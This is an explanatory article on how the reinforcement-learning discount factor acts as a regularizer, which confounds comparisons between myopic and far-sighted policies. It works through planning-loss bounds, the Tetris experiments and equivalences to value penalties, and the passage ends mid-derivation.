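# The discount factor as a hidden regularizer when myopic and far-sighted policies are compared

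## What is a myopic twin, and what is it meant to show?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, and a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one when γ is very close to 1.

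Suppose a trained program does something odd that lowers its reward at first, and researchers suspect that it learned to do so because of a larger reward that comes later. To test this, they can train a second program, called a myopic twin, in the same way but with a lower discount factor, and check whether it does the same thing. But the discount factor also affects how well a program learns from limited data, so the two may behave differently for reasons unrelated to when the reward arrives.

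### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, and the learner, or agent, picks an action. The environment then moves to a next state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. For a warehouse robot, the state might consist of its position and battery level, the actions might be driving, lifting and recharging, and each delivered parcel might bring a reward of 1. A policy is a rule that assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action, and training is the search for a good policy.

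A run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. Some tasks end, after a fixed number of steps or on reaching a terminal state, and one such run is an episode; others go on indefinitely. Either way, the usual score of a run is its discounted return,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the present action. Discounting need not express anyone's preference for early reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, gives mathematical reasons for it: in a task without an end, bounded rewards and a γ below 1 keep the return finite, and they guarantee that the standard methods of computing a best policy converge.

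Most algorithms use a value function, which is the expected discounted return from each state, or from each state and action, under a given policy. The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many algorithms therefore learn by repeatedly correcting the estimate for one state using the current estimate for the next, and then pick the action with the highest estimated value in each state. In these algorithms γ is part of every correction, so it affects learning as well as the final score.

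### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

If every reward equals 1, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards contribute substantially to the return. It is 1 step at γ = 0, 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99.

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the task continues after each step. A reward k steps away then arrives with probability γᵏ, which is the weight that discounting gives it, and the task lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses this equivalence to interpret discounting as a way of making a policy robust to the risk that the task ends early.

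The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.9, the first 10 steps hold only about 65 per cent of the total weight. A stricter measure, from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is the number of steps needed to cover all but a share ε of the weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For ε = 1 per cent, this is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

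A single choice can show how γ affects a decision. Suppose the robot can stop to recharge, in which case it makes one fewer delivery now and two extra deliveries 10 steps later, with everything else unchanged. Recharging has a net value of −1 + 2γ¹⁰, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.933.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Net value of recharging |
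|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 90 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 0.90 | +0.81 |

Recharging is a delayed-payoff strategy, meaning that it gives up reward now and is worthwhile only because of reward that arrives later. For an immediate loss c and a payoff b that arrives k steps later, the threshold for γ is (c/b)^(1/k), so it depends on the relative sizes of the loss and payoff as well as on the delay. A payoff of 3 instead of 2 would bring the threshold below 0.9. A delay of 100 steps instead of 10 would raise it to about 0.993, and then even a policy with γ = 0.99 would not recharge. A policy is therefore far-sighted or myopic only relative to a particular payoff, and a twin with γ = 0.95 would not be a test of the original example, since it too would recharge.

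The downside can also be missed reward. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes an environment designed to distinguish the two types of policy. One action always gives a small reward immediately and returns the agent to the start. The other leads along a chain of N steps that give almost no reward until the last, which gives more than N of the small rewards combined. A sufficiently myopic agent keeps taking the small reward, while a sufficiently far-sighted one follows the chain to the end.

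However, there may be more than one threshold. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two examples, each a fork in a road. In the first, the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch leads to a delayed reward of 200. The better choice switches once, from left to right, at a γ of just under 0.5. In the second, the left branch again gives 10, but the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is therefore worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily to matter, and above it, the loss that follows cancels too much of the gain. An experimenter who compared γ = 0.1 with γ = 0.9 on this fork would see both policies go left and could wrongly conclude that the discount factor makes no difference.

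### Two discount factors

So far γ has both defined what counts as a good policy and shaped the policy that the algorithm produces. Much of what follows depends on separating these two roles. The evaluation discount factor is part of the objective used to judge the finished policy. The training discount factor is the one the algorithm uses while it learns or plans. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, treat the first as a fixed part of the problem and the second as a setting of the planning algorithm, which they call the guidance discount factor. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) use the same name in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. It is also called the planning discount factor or planning horizon.

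The warehouse owner wants deliveries over a long shift, which an evaluation discount factor of 0.99 captures. An engineer may train the robot with 0.9 instead. The resulting policy will skip the recharging stop, losing 0.81 by the owner's measure each time. If the engineer had a perfect model of the warehouse and could compute the best policy exactly, training at 0.9 could at most tie with training at 0.99 on the owner's objective. The only reason to do it would be to save computation, as Jiang and colleagues note. But when the model is estimated from limited data, training with a lower discount factor can do better on the owner's objective, because it also acts as regularization.

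A myopic twin is a policy trained on the same task as its far-sighted counterpart but with a lower discount factor. Any comparison of their returns should use the same evaluation discount factor for both. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so scoring each policy with its own training discount factor would produce a tenfold gap even if the two behaved identically.

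### Three ways to make a twin myopic

The simplest way to make a myopic twin is to lower γ and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The weight on future rewards then falls off smoothly with delay, and no reward drops out entirely unless γ is 0.

A second way is to set a hard limit, the optimization horizon M, on how many steps of reward training counts. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) defines the return as the sum of the next M rewards. Within that window, γ can take any value, including 1. The algorithm learns a separate value function for each horizon and builds the one for M steps from the one for M − 1. The recursion ends at a horizon of 0, where the value is 0 by definition. The best action may differ from one horizon to the next.

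Smooth discounting weighs a payoff's size against its delay, so a large enough payoff can outweigh the delay at any γ above 0, whereas a hard limit excludes every payoff beyond it, whatever the size. In the recharging example with γ = 1 inside the window, a limit of M = 10 would exclude even a payoff of a thousand deliveries, while a limit of M = 11 counts the payoff in full. With smooth discounting at γ = 0.9, three deliveries instead of two are enough to make the stop worthwhile. One twin can therefore adopt a strategy that another rejects, even though both have a nominal horizon of 10 steps.

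The third way is single-step training, in which each action is shaped only by its own reward. The other two ways become single-step training when γ = 0 or M = 1, because either setting removes every term of the return after R₁. A published example is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a method in which the immediate reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

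Limits between one step and the full episode are harder to reason about because the window moves with the agent, so a reward outside it at one step can be inside it at the next. Farquhar and colleagues point out that rewards beyond the limit can then still have an indirect effect, because they shape the agent's later actions, which change the rewards inside the earlier window. Publications also differ by one in how they count steps. The formula for an M-step limit in *MONA* adds up M + 1 rewards, but the same paper labels single-step training as horizon 1, which matches how De Asis and colleagues count.

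In all three cases, "myopic" describes the training objective. A policy trained on a myopic objective can still behave coherently over many steps. For example, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) can write a coherent paragraph.

### The inference under test

The idea behind the comparison is older than the experiments that use it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on human feedback, observed that an agent that maximizes only its present reward has no incentive to accept a loss now for a gain later. It added that such agents might be less prone to some failures caused by badly specified rewards, since those failures may bring reward only after several steps.

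This reasoning can be reversed to give a diagnostic. If the far-sighted policy shows a behaviour and its myopic twin does not, we infer that the far-sighted policy learned the behaviour for its delayed payoff. For example, if the robot trained at 0.99 recharges and the robot trained at 0.9 does not, the natural explanation is that the first robot learned to recharge because of the two extra deliveries.

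The inference works like a controlled experiment, and like any such experiment it can be confounded if a second factor changes along with the one under study and could produce the same result by itself. The obvious candidates are the amount and kind of training data, the reward function, the network size and the length of training, and a careful experimenter holds these fixed.

The way learning responds to limited data is harder to hold fixed. A learner overfits when it picks up accidents of its training data that do not hold in general. A robot that happened to find one aisle empty on its only three trips there may come to prefer it for no good reason. Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into bias, the error that remains when estimates are averaged over many data sets, and variance, the scatter of estimates from one data set to the next. Overfitting shows up mainly as variance.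 Regularization is any change to learning that limits how closely the result fits the training data, and it usually reduces variance but adds some bias.

Lowering γ reduces the weight of late rewards, but Amit and colleagues also classify it as a method of regularization, called discount regularization. A difference between the twins therefore may not come from payoff timing. The robot trained at 0.9 may skip recharging because two deliveries 10 steps away no longer make up for what it loses by recharging. Or it may skip recharging because it fits its data less closely, and would have dropped a habit picked up from a few lucky runs whether or not the payoff was delayed. Giving the twins identical data, networks and training time does not separate these explanations, because the same change to γ causes both effects.

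## Why can planning with a lower discount factor do better on the long-term objective?

A lower training discount factor can do better only when the planner's model is flawed, because planning further ahead also means acting on more of the model's errors. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a detour through a side aisle. If it does, it makes one fewer delivery now, but two extra deliveries 10 steps later if the aisle is clear and none if it is blocked. The aisle is actually clear on 40 per cent of trips. At the owner's discount factor of 0.99, the detour is worth −1 + 0.4 × 2 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.28, so the robot should avoid it.

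The engineer has to estimate the 40 per cent chance that the aisle is clear from three trial trips. There is a 35 per cent chance that it will be clear on at least two of them, in which case a planner with γ = 0.99 will calculate that the detour is worthwhile and take it every time. A planner with γ = 0.9 will never take it, for the same reason that it skips the recharging stop, so the lower discount factor gives the better result by the owner's long-term measure.

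If the aisle is clear on 80 per cent of trips instead, the detour is worth about +0.45. The planner with γ = 0.99 now takes it in about 90 per cent of cases, while the planner with γ = 0.9 still never takes it and loses about 0.45 each time. A lower discount factor keeps the planner from pursuing delayed payoffs that don't exist, but it also makes the planner ignore real ones.

Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off for certainty-equivalence planning, which means estimating a model from data and then planning as if the model were the true environment. Call the true environment M, the estimated model M̂, and the best policy for a model at a given discount factor π(model, γ). Let V(π, s) be the value of following policy π from state s in the true environment, at the evaluation discount factor γ_eval. The planning loss is then

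planning loss = max over s of [ V(π(M, γ_eval), s) − V(π(M̂, γ), s) ]

The planning loss is the most that the planned policy can fall short of the best possible policy from any starting state. The best training discount factor is the one that minimizes this loss.

The explanation for why the best discount factor for planning can lie below γ_eval borrows from supervised learning, where a program fits a model to labelled examples. With few examples, the program is more likely to overfit if it chooses from a very large class of models. In planning, the samples used to estimate M̂ correspond to the examples, and the policies that might turn out optimal correspond to the class of models. The analogy also requires a proof that γ controls the size of this policy class.

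### How the discount factor limits the available policies

For a fixed set of states S, set of actions A and reward function, the set Π(γ) contains every policy that is optimal at discount factor γ under at least one choice of transition probabilities. Theorem 1 of the paper describes how this set grows with γ.

At γ = 0, the set contains a single policy if no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward. That policy chooses the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, the set can gain policies but not lose them. If the highest reward is not available in every state, then for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, that means at least 256 of 1,024.

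To prove that no policy leaves, take a policy that is optimal at γ under some transition probabilities T. For any higher discount factor γ′, we need to find an environment in which the same policy is optimal. Jiang and colleagues build one by adding pauses. With probability α the environment stays in its current state whatever the agent does, and otherwise it moves as before:

T′(s, a, s′) = (1 − α) T(s, a, s′) + α · [1 if s′ = s, otherwise 0]

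Write r for a policy's immediate rewards and P for the operation of averaging over its next states under T. The policy's value V′ in the new environment, at γ′, satisfies

V′ = r + γ′αV′ + γ′(1 − α)PV′

Moving the middle term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ′α gives

V′ = r/(1 − γ′α) + [γ′(1 − α)/(1 − γ′α)] PV′

This is the ordinary equation for a value function, with all rewards multiplied by the same constant and the expression in square brackets as the discount factor. Setting that expression equal to γ gives α = (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ), which lies between 0 and 1. Every policy's value in the new environment is then (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′) times its old value at γ. Multiplying all values by the same positive number does not change their order, so the original policy is still optimal. For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, α is about 0.91, so the new environment moves on once every 11 steps on average and all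 values are 10 times as large.

The proof for γ close to 1 constructs an environment using two states, one where the highest reward is available and another whose best reward is lower. It considers any policy that chooses the highest-reward action in those two states, whatever it does elsewhere. Following the policy leads permanently to the higher-reward state, and any deviation leads permanently to the lower-reward state. When γ is high enough, the permanent difference in reward outweighs any immediate loss, so the policy is optimal. The count follows because the policy's actions in the other |S| − 2 states are arbitrary.

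The construction also shows that lowering γ rules out policies that make large immediate sacrifices. An action can be optimal only if later rewards can make up for the immediate reward it gives up. They can make up for at most γ/(1−γ) times the gap between the best reward available in the most rewarding state and the best available in the least rewarding one. That multiplier is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. A lower γ rules out these policies whether the later rewards are real or an error in the model.

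Two conditions limit what the theorem implies about a pair of twins. The reward function must stay fixed, because otherwise any policy could be made optimal at any γ by rewarding whatever it does. Also, Π(γ) covers every possible set of transition probabilities. A single known environment usually has one best policy at each γ, and the theorem does not describe how that policy differs between two discount factors.

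The theorem also leaves open whether the set grows gradually or suddenly. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) estimated its growth for environments with 10 states and 2 actions. They fixed the rewards and drew random transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count grew gradually. They fitted it with the curve 11e^γ − 10, which rises from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. That is far below 256, presumably because random transitions rarely resemble the specially chosen ones in the proof. In typical environments, then, the set may be much smaller than the theorem allows.

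### A bound on the planning loss

Theorem 2 connects the size of the class to the planning loss. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, that the planner knows the true reward function, and that the data contain n samples of the next state for every pair of state and action. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ Rmax (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax / (1 − γ)²] √[ (1/2n) log( 2|S||A||Π(γ)| / δ ) ]

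The first term, which we call the horizon term, accounts for the loss from planning with too low a discount factor. It equals Rmax times the difference between the two effective horizons and falls to zero when γ reaches γ_eval.

The model-error term bounds the loss from planning in M̂ instead of M, and it rises with γ. It has one factor of 1/(1−γ) because the values estimated from the samples can be as large as Rmax/(1−γ), and another because errors at each step add up over the effective horizon. The 2 allows for the planner both overestimating the value of the policy it picks and underestimating the value of the best one. The number of policies appears because the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. More data shrinks this term but not the horizon term.

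The table illustrates the trade-off for γ_eval = 0.99, 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, with losses in units of Rmax. For simplicity, it uses the full count of 1,024 policies at every γ.

| γ | Horizon term | 2/(1−γ)² | Bound, n = 20 | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 2 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 8 | 103 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 200 | 207 | 95 | 92 |
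| 0.95 | 80 | 800 | 547 | 101 | 87 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20,000 | 11,669 | 522 | 165 |

No policy can lose more than 100, because that is the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. A bound of 100 or more is therefore useless, and every entry in the table for 20 samples per pair is that high. With 10,000 samples per pair, the lowest entry is 95, at γ = 0.9, and unlimited data would only reduce that bound to 90.

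Because the bound is so loose, it is useful mainly for showing that changing γ reduces one source of loss while increasing the other, and that the γ that minimizes the bound rises with more data. It does not show which γ is best in a real task, or even that a γ below γ_eval is better there, because a policy with a smaller bound on its loss may still have a larger loss.

Almost all of the growth in the bound's model-error term as γ rises comes from errors that add up over a longer horizon, so the bound is also weak evidence that the number of available policies matters most. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies 2/(1−γ)² by 10,000. The number of policies has a much smaller effect because it sits inside a logarithm and a square root, and replacing 1,024 policies with one would shrink the term by only about 30 per cent. When Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound, they likewise found that its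 pattern hardly depended on the shape they assumed for the policy count.

Lefebvre and Durand (2024) object in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that the bound ignores the structure of the environment. An environment with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes. Lowering γ doesn't reduce long-term performance as long as γ stays above that threshold, yet the horizon term is positive for every γ below γ_eval. If actions don't affect the next state, even planning with γ = 0 doesn't reduce long-term performance.

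Lefebvre and Durand replace the generic terms with two properties of the environment: how strongly actions affect transitions, and how much the value of the best policy varies from state to state. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* had already used structural properties to bound the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand's bound extends this to estimated models and is tighter than Theorem 2 when the loss due to model error is small enough, but computing it requires knowing the true environment, which a planner does not.

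Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper drops the assumption that the planner knows the rewards. It replaces the policy count with Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by how well it can fit random noise. Each sample gets a random label of +1 or −1, and the complexity is how closely the best-fitting function in the class matches those labels, averaged over many random assignments.

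Each function in this case gives the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under one policy. The class includes every policy at every γ, so a lower γ reduces complexity by making the policies' values smaller and more alike, not by excluding policies. Jiang and colleagues measured this complexity in 10,000 random environments and found that on average it rose steadily with γ, but they did not prove that it always does.

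All of these results concern planning with an estimated model in an environment with finitely many states. They do not cover an agent that learns directly from experience, using a neural network and no explicit model.

### What happened in random environments

The experiments are more persuasive than the bound because they measure the loss itself. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, with random probabilities, and each state-action pair had a random average reward between 0 and 1. They evaluated policies with a discount factor of 0.99.

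For each environment, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with 10 random actions per trajectory. The smallest size has 50 steps for 20 state-action pairs, an average of 2.5 steps per pair. They estimated a model from each data set, computed the best policy for that model at each of 11 discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured each policy's loss in the true environment.

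As γ rose, the loss fell and then rose again, reaching its minimum at a γ below 0.99. With more data, the loss was lower overall and the minimum moved to a higher γ. The best γ, averaged over all the environments, was well below 0.99 at every data size. The best γ also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual environment, so the pattern was not just a product of averaging.

A related experiment shows that this is overfitting. Jiang and colleagues estimated a model from between 2 and 20 samples per state-action pair, then scored the same policies in both the model and the true environment. In the estimated model, a higher γ always gave a better score. In the true environment, scores improved up to a point as γ increased, then got worse. Planning with too high a γ therefore fitted the policy to features of the model that the environment did not share.

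Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped loss in the same kind of environments, and also without changing γ. In a simulated spacecraft-landing task, they trained policy networks of different sizes in a learned model. Larger networks kept doing better in the model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the actual task. This supports the idea that a planner with more freedom can fit a model's errors more closely, whether that freedom comes from the discount factor or from another source, such as network size.

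The best γ depends on how accurate the model is, and more data is one way to make it accurate. Prior knowledge is another. *POMRL* (2022) found that when the planner started with accurate prior knowledge of the transitions, giving that knowledge more weight lowered the planning loss and raised the best γ, even when the number of samples stayed the same.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a hard limit on planning depth. They tested UCT, an algorithm that plans by simulating futures from the current state, on the RockSample benchmark. UCT had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations, so its estimates of future reward were still imprecise. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision, an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. The researchers tuned the algorithm's exploration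 setting separately for each depth, which makes it less likely that a setting suited only to short horizons caused the result.

### Choosing the discount factor from data

A planner does not know the true environment, so it cannot directly identify the γ with the lowest loss. Jiang and colleagues tested cross-validation, a standard way to choose settings in supervised learning. They divided the recorded steps at random into three equal parts and estimated one model from two parts and a validation model from the third. They then planned in the first model at each candidate γ and scored the resulting policies in the validation model, always at γ_eval. After repeating this with each part as the validation set, they chose the γ with the highest average score.

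No fixed discount factor did best at every data size. Planning had a large loss with γ = 0.3 when data were plentiful and with γ = 0.99 when data were scarce. Choosing γ by cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed value at each data size, on average over 10,000 random environments.

The method can give biased estimates of a policy's long-run value, a problem that cross-validation does not usually have in supervised learning. This value depends nonlinearly on the validation model's transition probabilities, so the estimate can be wrong on average even if the probabilities are right on average. A model built from few samples also tends to contain too little randomness, which can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

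A discount factor chosen by cross-validation depends on the data as well as the task. Cross-validation may select 0.6 because the planner had too little data to predict rewards more than a few steps away, even if those rewards are important.

### An earlier result from Tetris

The finding that a lower discount factor can improve long-term performance predates the 2015 paper. Petrik and Scherrer's *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* reported a large effect in Tetris in 2008. The score was the number of lines removed in a game, and a line counts the same whenever the player removes it, so the natural discount factor for evaluation is 1. Their algorithm estimated the value of each board from a set of standard features. Training with γ = 1 produced a policy that removed about 4,000 lines per game, while training with γ between 0.84 and 0.88 raised this to slightly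 more than 20,000. The best earlier results from this family of algorithms were around 6,000.

Someone who assumed that these two policies differed only in their discount factors would see them play very differently. But the pursuit of delayed reward could not explain the far-sighted policy's results, because that policy collected much less reward than the myopic one over the whole game.

Jiang and colleagues (2015) studied errors from having too few samples, whereas Petrik and Scherrer studied errors from a value function too simple to represent the true values. Their bound has the same horizon term, plus an approximation term that grows with γ. In one example with an evaluation discount factor of 0.9, the sum of the two terms was lowest at a training discount factor of about 0.8.

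Petrik and Scherrer then showed that their own bound was too loose to explain the Tetris result. The bound allows the approximation error to grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ)³, but in any fixed environment the error can grow no faster than 1/(1−γ), the same rate as the effective horizon. Lowering γ may therefore add as much error as it removes.

They also proposed an explanation based on sparse rewards. A Tetris board is 10 squares wide and each piece fills 4, so a player can remove a line only about once every 2.5 moves, while approximation errors arise at every move. Lowering γ therefore removes more error than reward. Even by this argument, a lower γ should help only when the approximation is poor. In their worked example, which used 0.99 in place of the natural discount factor, the error had to be at least 40 per cent of the largest possible value for a lower γ to help. Giving every board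 the same mid-range value would keep the error within 50 per cent.

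## Which explicit regularizers is a lower discount factor equivalent to?

Lowering the training discount factor can be equivalent to adding an explicit regularizer. Amit and colleagues add a penalty on large value estimates to a learner that keeps the evaluation discount factor, and it learns the same parameters as a learner with a lower γ. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, instead alter a planner's transition probabilities. Their planner chooses the same policy as one with a lower γ but assigns different values to the states.

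### A penalty on large value estimates

Amit and colleagues work with temporal-difference (TD) learning, a family of methods that correct the value estimate for one state using the estimate for a later one. The simplest member, TD(0), evaluates a fixed policy. It takes one recorded step at a time, from state s with reward r to next state s′, and adjusts the parameters θ of the value function V:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ] ∇V(s)

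The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate, V(s), and a better informed one, r + γV(s′). The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the gradient ∇V(s) is the direction of parameter change that raises V(s) fastest. TD(0) treats V(s′) as a fixed number, even though it also depends on θ. In the batch version that Amit and colleagues study, the algorithm draws steps at random from a finite data set and reuses them, so the result is limited by the amount of data rather than the number of updates.

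Their Proposition 1 compares a run at a lower γ with a run at γ_eval that has an added penalty, larger rewards and a smaller learning rate:

penalty = λV(s)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)

reward scale = γ_eval/γ

learning-rate scale = γ/γ_eval

If both runs start from the same parameters and sample the same steps in the same order, their parameters match after every update. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the regularized run uses λ = 0.05, and its rewards are 1.1 times and its learning rate 0.909 times those of the run with the lower discount factor.

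The proof rearranges a single update. Taking a factor of γ/γ_eval out of the bracket gives

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γ_eval) [ (γ_eval/γ) r + γ_eval V(s′) − (γ_eval/γ) V(s) ]

The factor in front is the learning-rate scale. Inside the bracket, the reward is rescaled and the next state's value is multiplied by γ_eval. The only difference from an ordinary update at γ_eval is that the coefficient of V(s) is γ_eval/γ instead of 1. The excess is (γ_eval − γ)/γ, or 2λ, and subtracting 2λV(s)∇V(s) is the gradient step for a penalty of λV(s)². So if the two methods start with the same parameters, by induction their parameters agree after every update.

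Suppose a robot stays in one state and earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the state is worth 10. At γ_eval = 0.99 with rewards of 1.1, it would be worth 110, but the penalty reduces that to 10. Without the larger reward, the penalized value would be about 9.1. In a table with one entry per state, leaving out the reward scale multiplies every value by 0.909, which keeps them in the same order, but with a neural network the order is not guaranteed to stay the same.

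A factor of 2 also matters when implementing the penalty. The update above follows the gradient of half the squared gap, so the matching loss is half the squared gap plus λV². Amit and colleagues write the loss with the full squared gap, which would make the penalty half as strong relative to the data.

They call the penalty activation regularization, after a technique for training recurrent neural networks that penalizes the outputs of a network's units instead of its weights. The standard alternative, an L2 penalty, sums the squares of the parameters. A network can have large weights and small outputs, or the reverse, so the two penalties generally favour different solutions.

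They coincide in a special case. Suppose V is linear, meaning that each state has a list of features φ(s) and V(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ. Averaged over the states in the data, the penalty is then

λ E[V(s)²] = λ θᵀ E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] θ

If the matrix E[φφᵀ] is diagonal, this is a weighted L2 penalty, with a separate weight for each parameter. If the diagonal entries are also equal, it is an ordinary L2 penalty. For a table of values, the matrix is always diagonal because each state has its own parameter, and the diagonal entries are equal if all states are equally common in the data. With 10 equally common states and λ = 0.05, the L2 coefficient is 0.05/10 = 0.005. Even then, an L2 penalty at γ_eval exactly matches a lower γ only with the changes to the reward and learning rate.

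When state values are stored in a table and visits are uneven, the penalty on each state is proportional to its share of the data. A state that accounts for half of the data has 50 times the penalty of one that accounts for 1 per cent, and a state that never appears has no penalty. Amit and colleagues conclude that rarely visited states are less regularized and expected a lower γ to help less when the data are uneven.

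With a lower γ, the penalty on a state's value and the data's influence on it are both proportional to the state's share of the data, so their balance is the same in every visited state. An ordinary L2 penalty is instead equally strong for every parameter, so it has the most influence where data are scarcest, which is usually the purpose of a regularizer.

### How far the first equivalence extends

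The rearrangement works however the next state's value is estimated. Amit and colleagues apply it to SARSA, a relative of TD(0) that learns a value Q(s, a) for each state-action pair, and the penalty becomes λQ(s, a)². They also apply it to Expected SARSA, which averages over the policy's next actions instead of using the one in the data. The same algebra would cover algorithms that use the highest-valued next action or take the next state's value from an older copy of the network.

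The two runs' gradients differ only by a constant factor. The learning-rate change therefore matters for plain gradient steps but would hardly matter for an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

The equivalence is less complete for m-step TD, which adds up m recorded rewards before it uses an estimated value. The ratio γ_eval/γ now appears to the power m:

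λ = [ (γ_eval/γ)^m − 1 ] / 2

For our pair of discount factors, λ grows from 0.05 at m = 1 to about 0.80 at m = 10, and the reward scale grows from 1.1 to about 2.6. But the m rewards inside the window keep their original weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on, where γ is the lower discount factor. The converted algorithm applies γ_eval only to the value at the end of the window, so it is not an ordinary m-step learner at γ_eval with a penalty added.

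For least-squares TD, which solves for the parameters of a linear value function directly, Amit and colleagues give a version with a different extra term. This term multiplies the features of each state by those of the next state, whereas a penalty on V² would multiply the features of each state by themselves. They state that the term becomes an L2 penalty when the features are orthonormal, but this does not follow from the formula. In the tabular case, for example, the term records how often one state follows another. With the rearrangement used for TD(0), in which the rewards are scaled by γ_eval/γ, the extra term becomes 2λ times the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, which corresponds to a penalty on V².

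### Discounting as partial termination

In certainty-equivalence planning, which Rathnam and colleagues take as their starting point, the training discount factor enters the equation for a policy's value only as the product γT, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities. This product can also be written with the evaluation discount factor:

γT = γ_eval [ (1 − ε)T + ε · 0 ], where ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval

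The 0 is a matrix of zeros and represents the end of the task, after which there is no more reward. Its rows do not add up to 1, so it does not describe a move to any state. Planning at 0.9 is therefore the same as planning at 0.99 with an extra 9.1 per cent chance that the task ends at each step. With γ_eval = 1, this becomes the familiar interpretation of discounting, in which the task has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

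So far the two versions differ only in notation, and all values are the same in both. The best policy stays the same even if, with probability ε, the environment moves to a state drawn from some fixed distribution instead of ending the task.

### Mixing every transition with the same distribution

Theorem 1 of Rathnam and colleagues compares two planners with the same states, actions and rewards. One uses the transition probabilities T and the lower discount factor γ = (1 − ε)γ_eval. The other uses γ_eval and the mixed probabilities

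(1 − ε) T(s, a, s′) + ε v(s′)

Here v is any probability distribution over next states that is the same for every state and action. The two planners have the same optimal policy. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proved this for a uniform v, and *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any v.

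The warehouse robot's recharging stop, with its two extra deliveries 10 steps later, shows why the choice of v does not matter. Suppose that each step has a 9.1 per cent chance of replacing the robot's position and battery level with random ones. The new values do not depend on whether the robot recharged, so after a replacement the stop makes no further difference. The chance of 10 steps without a replacement is about 39 per cent. Multiplying this by 0.99¹⁰ gives the later deliveries a weight of 0.35, the same as at γ = 0.9 without replacements. Recharging is worth −0.30 in both cases.

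The general proof starts with the equation for the best achievable value of each state-action pair under the mixed probabilities. Let V(s′) be the highest value of Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ_eval (1 − ε) Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) + γ_eval ε Σ v(s′) V(s′)

where both sums run over all next states s′. The last term does not depend on s or a, because v is the same for all of them and the sum covers every s′. It is therefore a single number, c. Since γ_eval(1 − ε) equals γ, the equation becomes

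Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + c + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

This is the equation for the original environment at the lower discount factor, with c added to every reward. An extra c at every step raises the value of every action in every state by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so removing c doesn't change the optimal policy.

Although the policies match, the values can be far apart. Solving for c shows that the mixed environment adds

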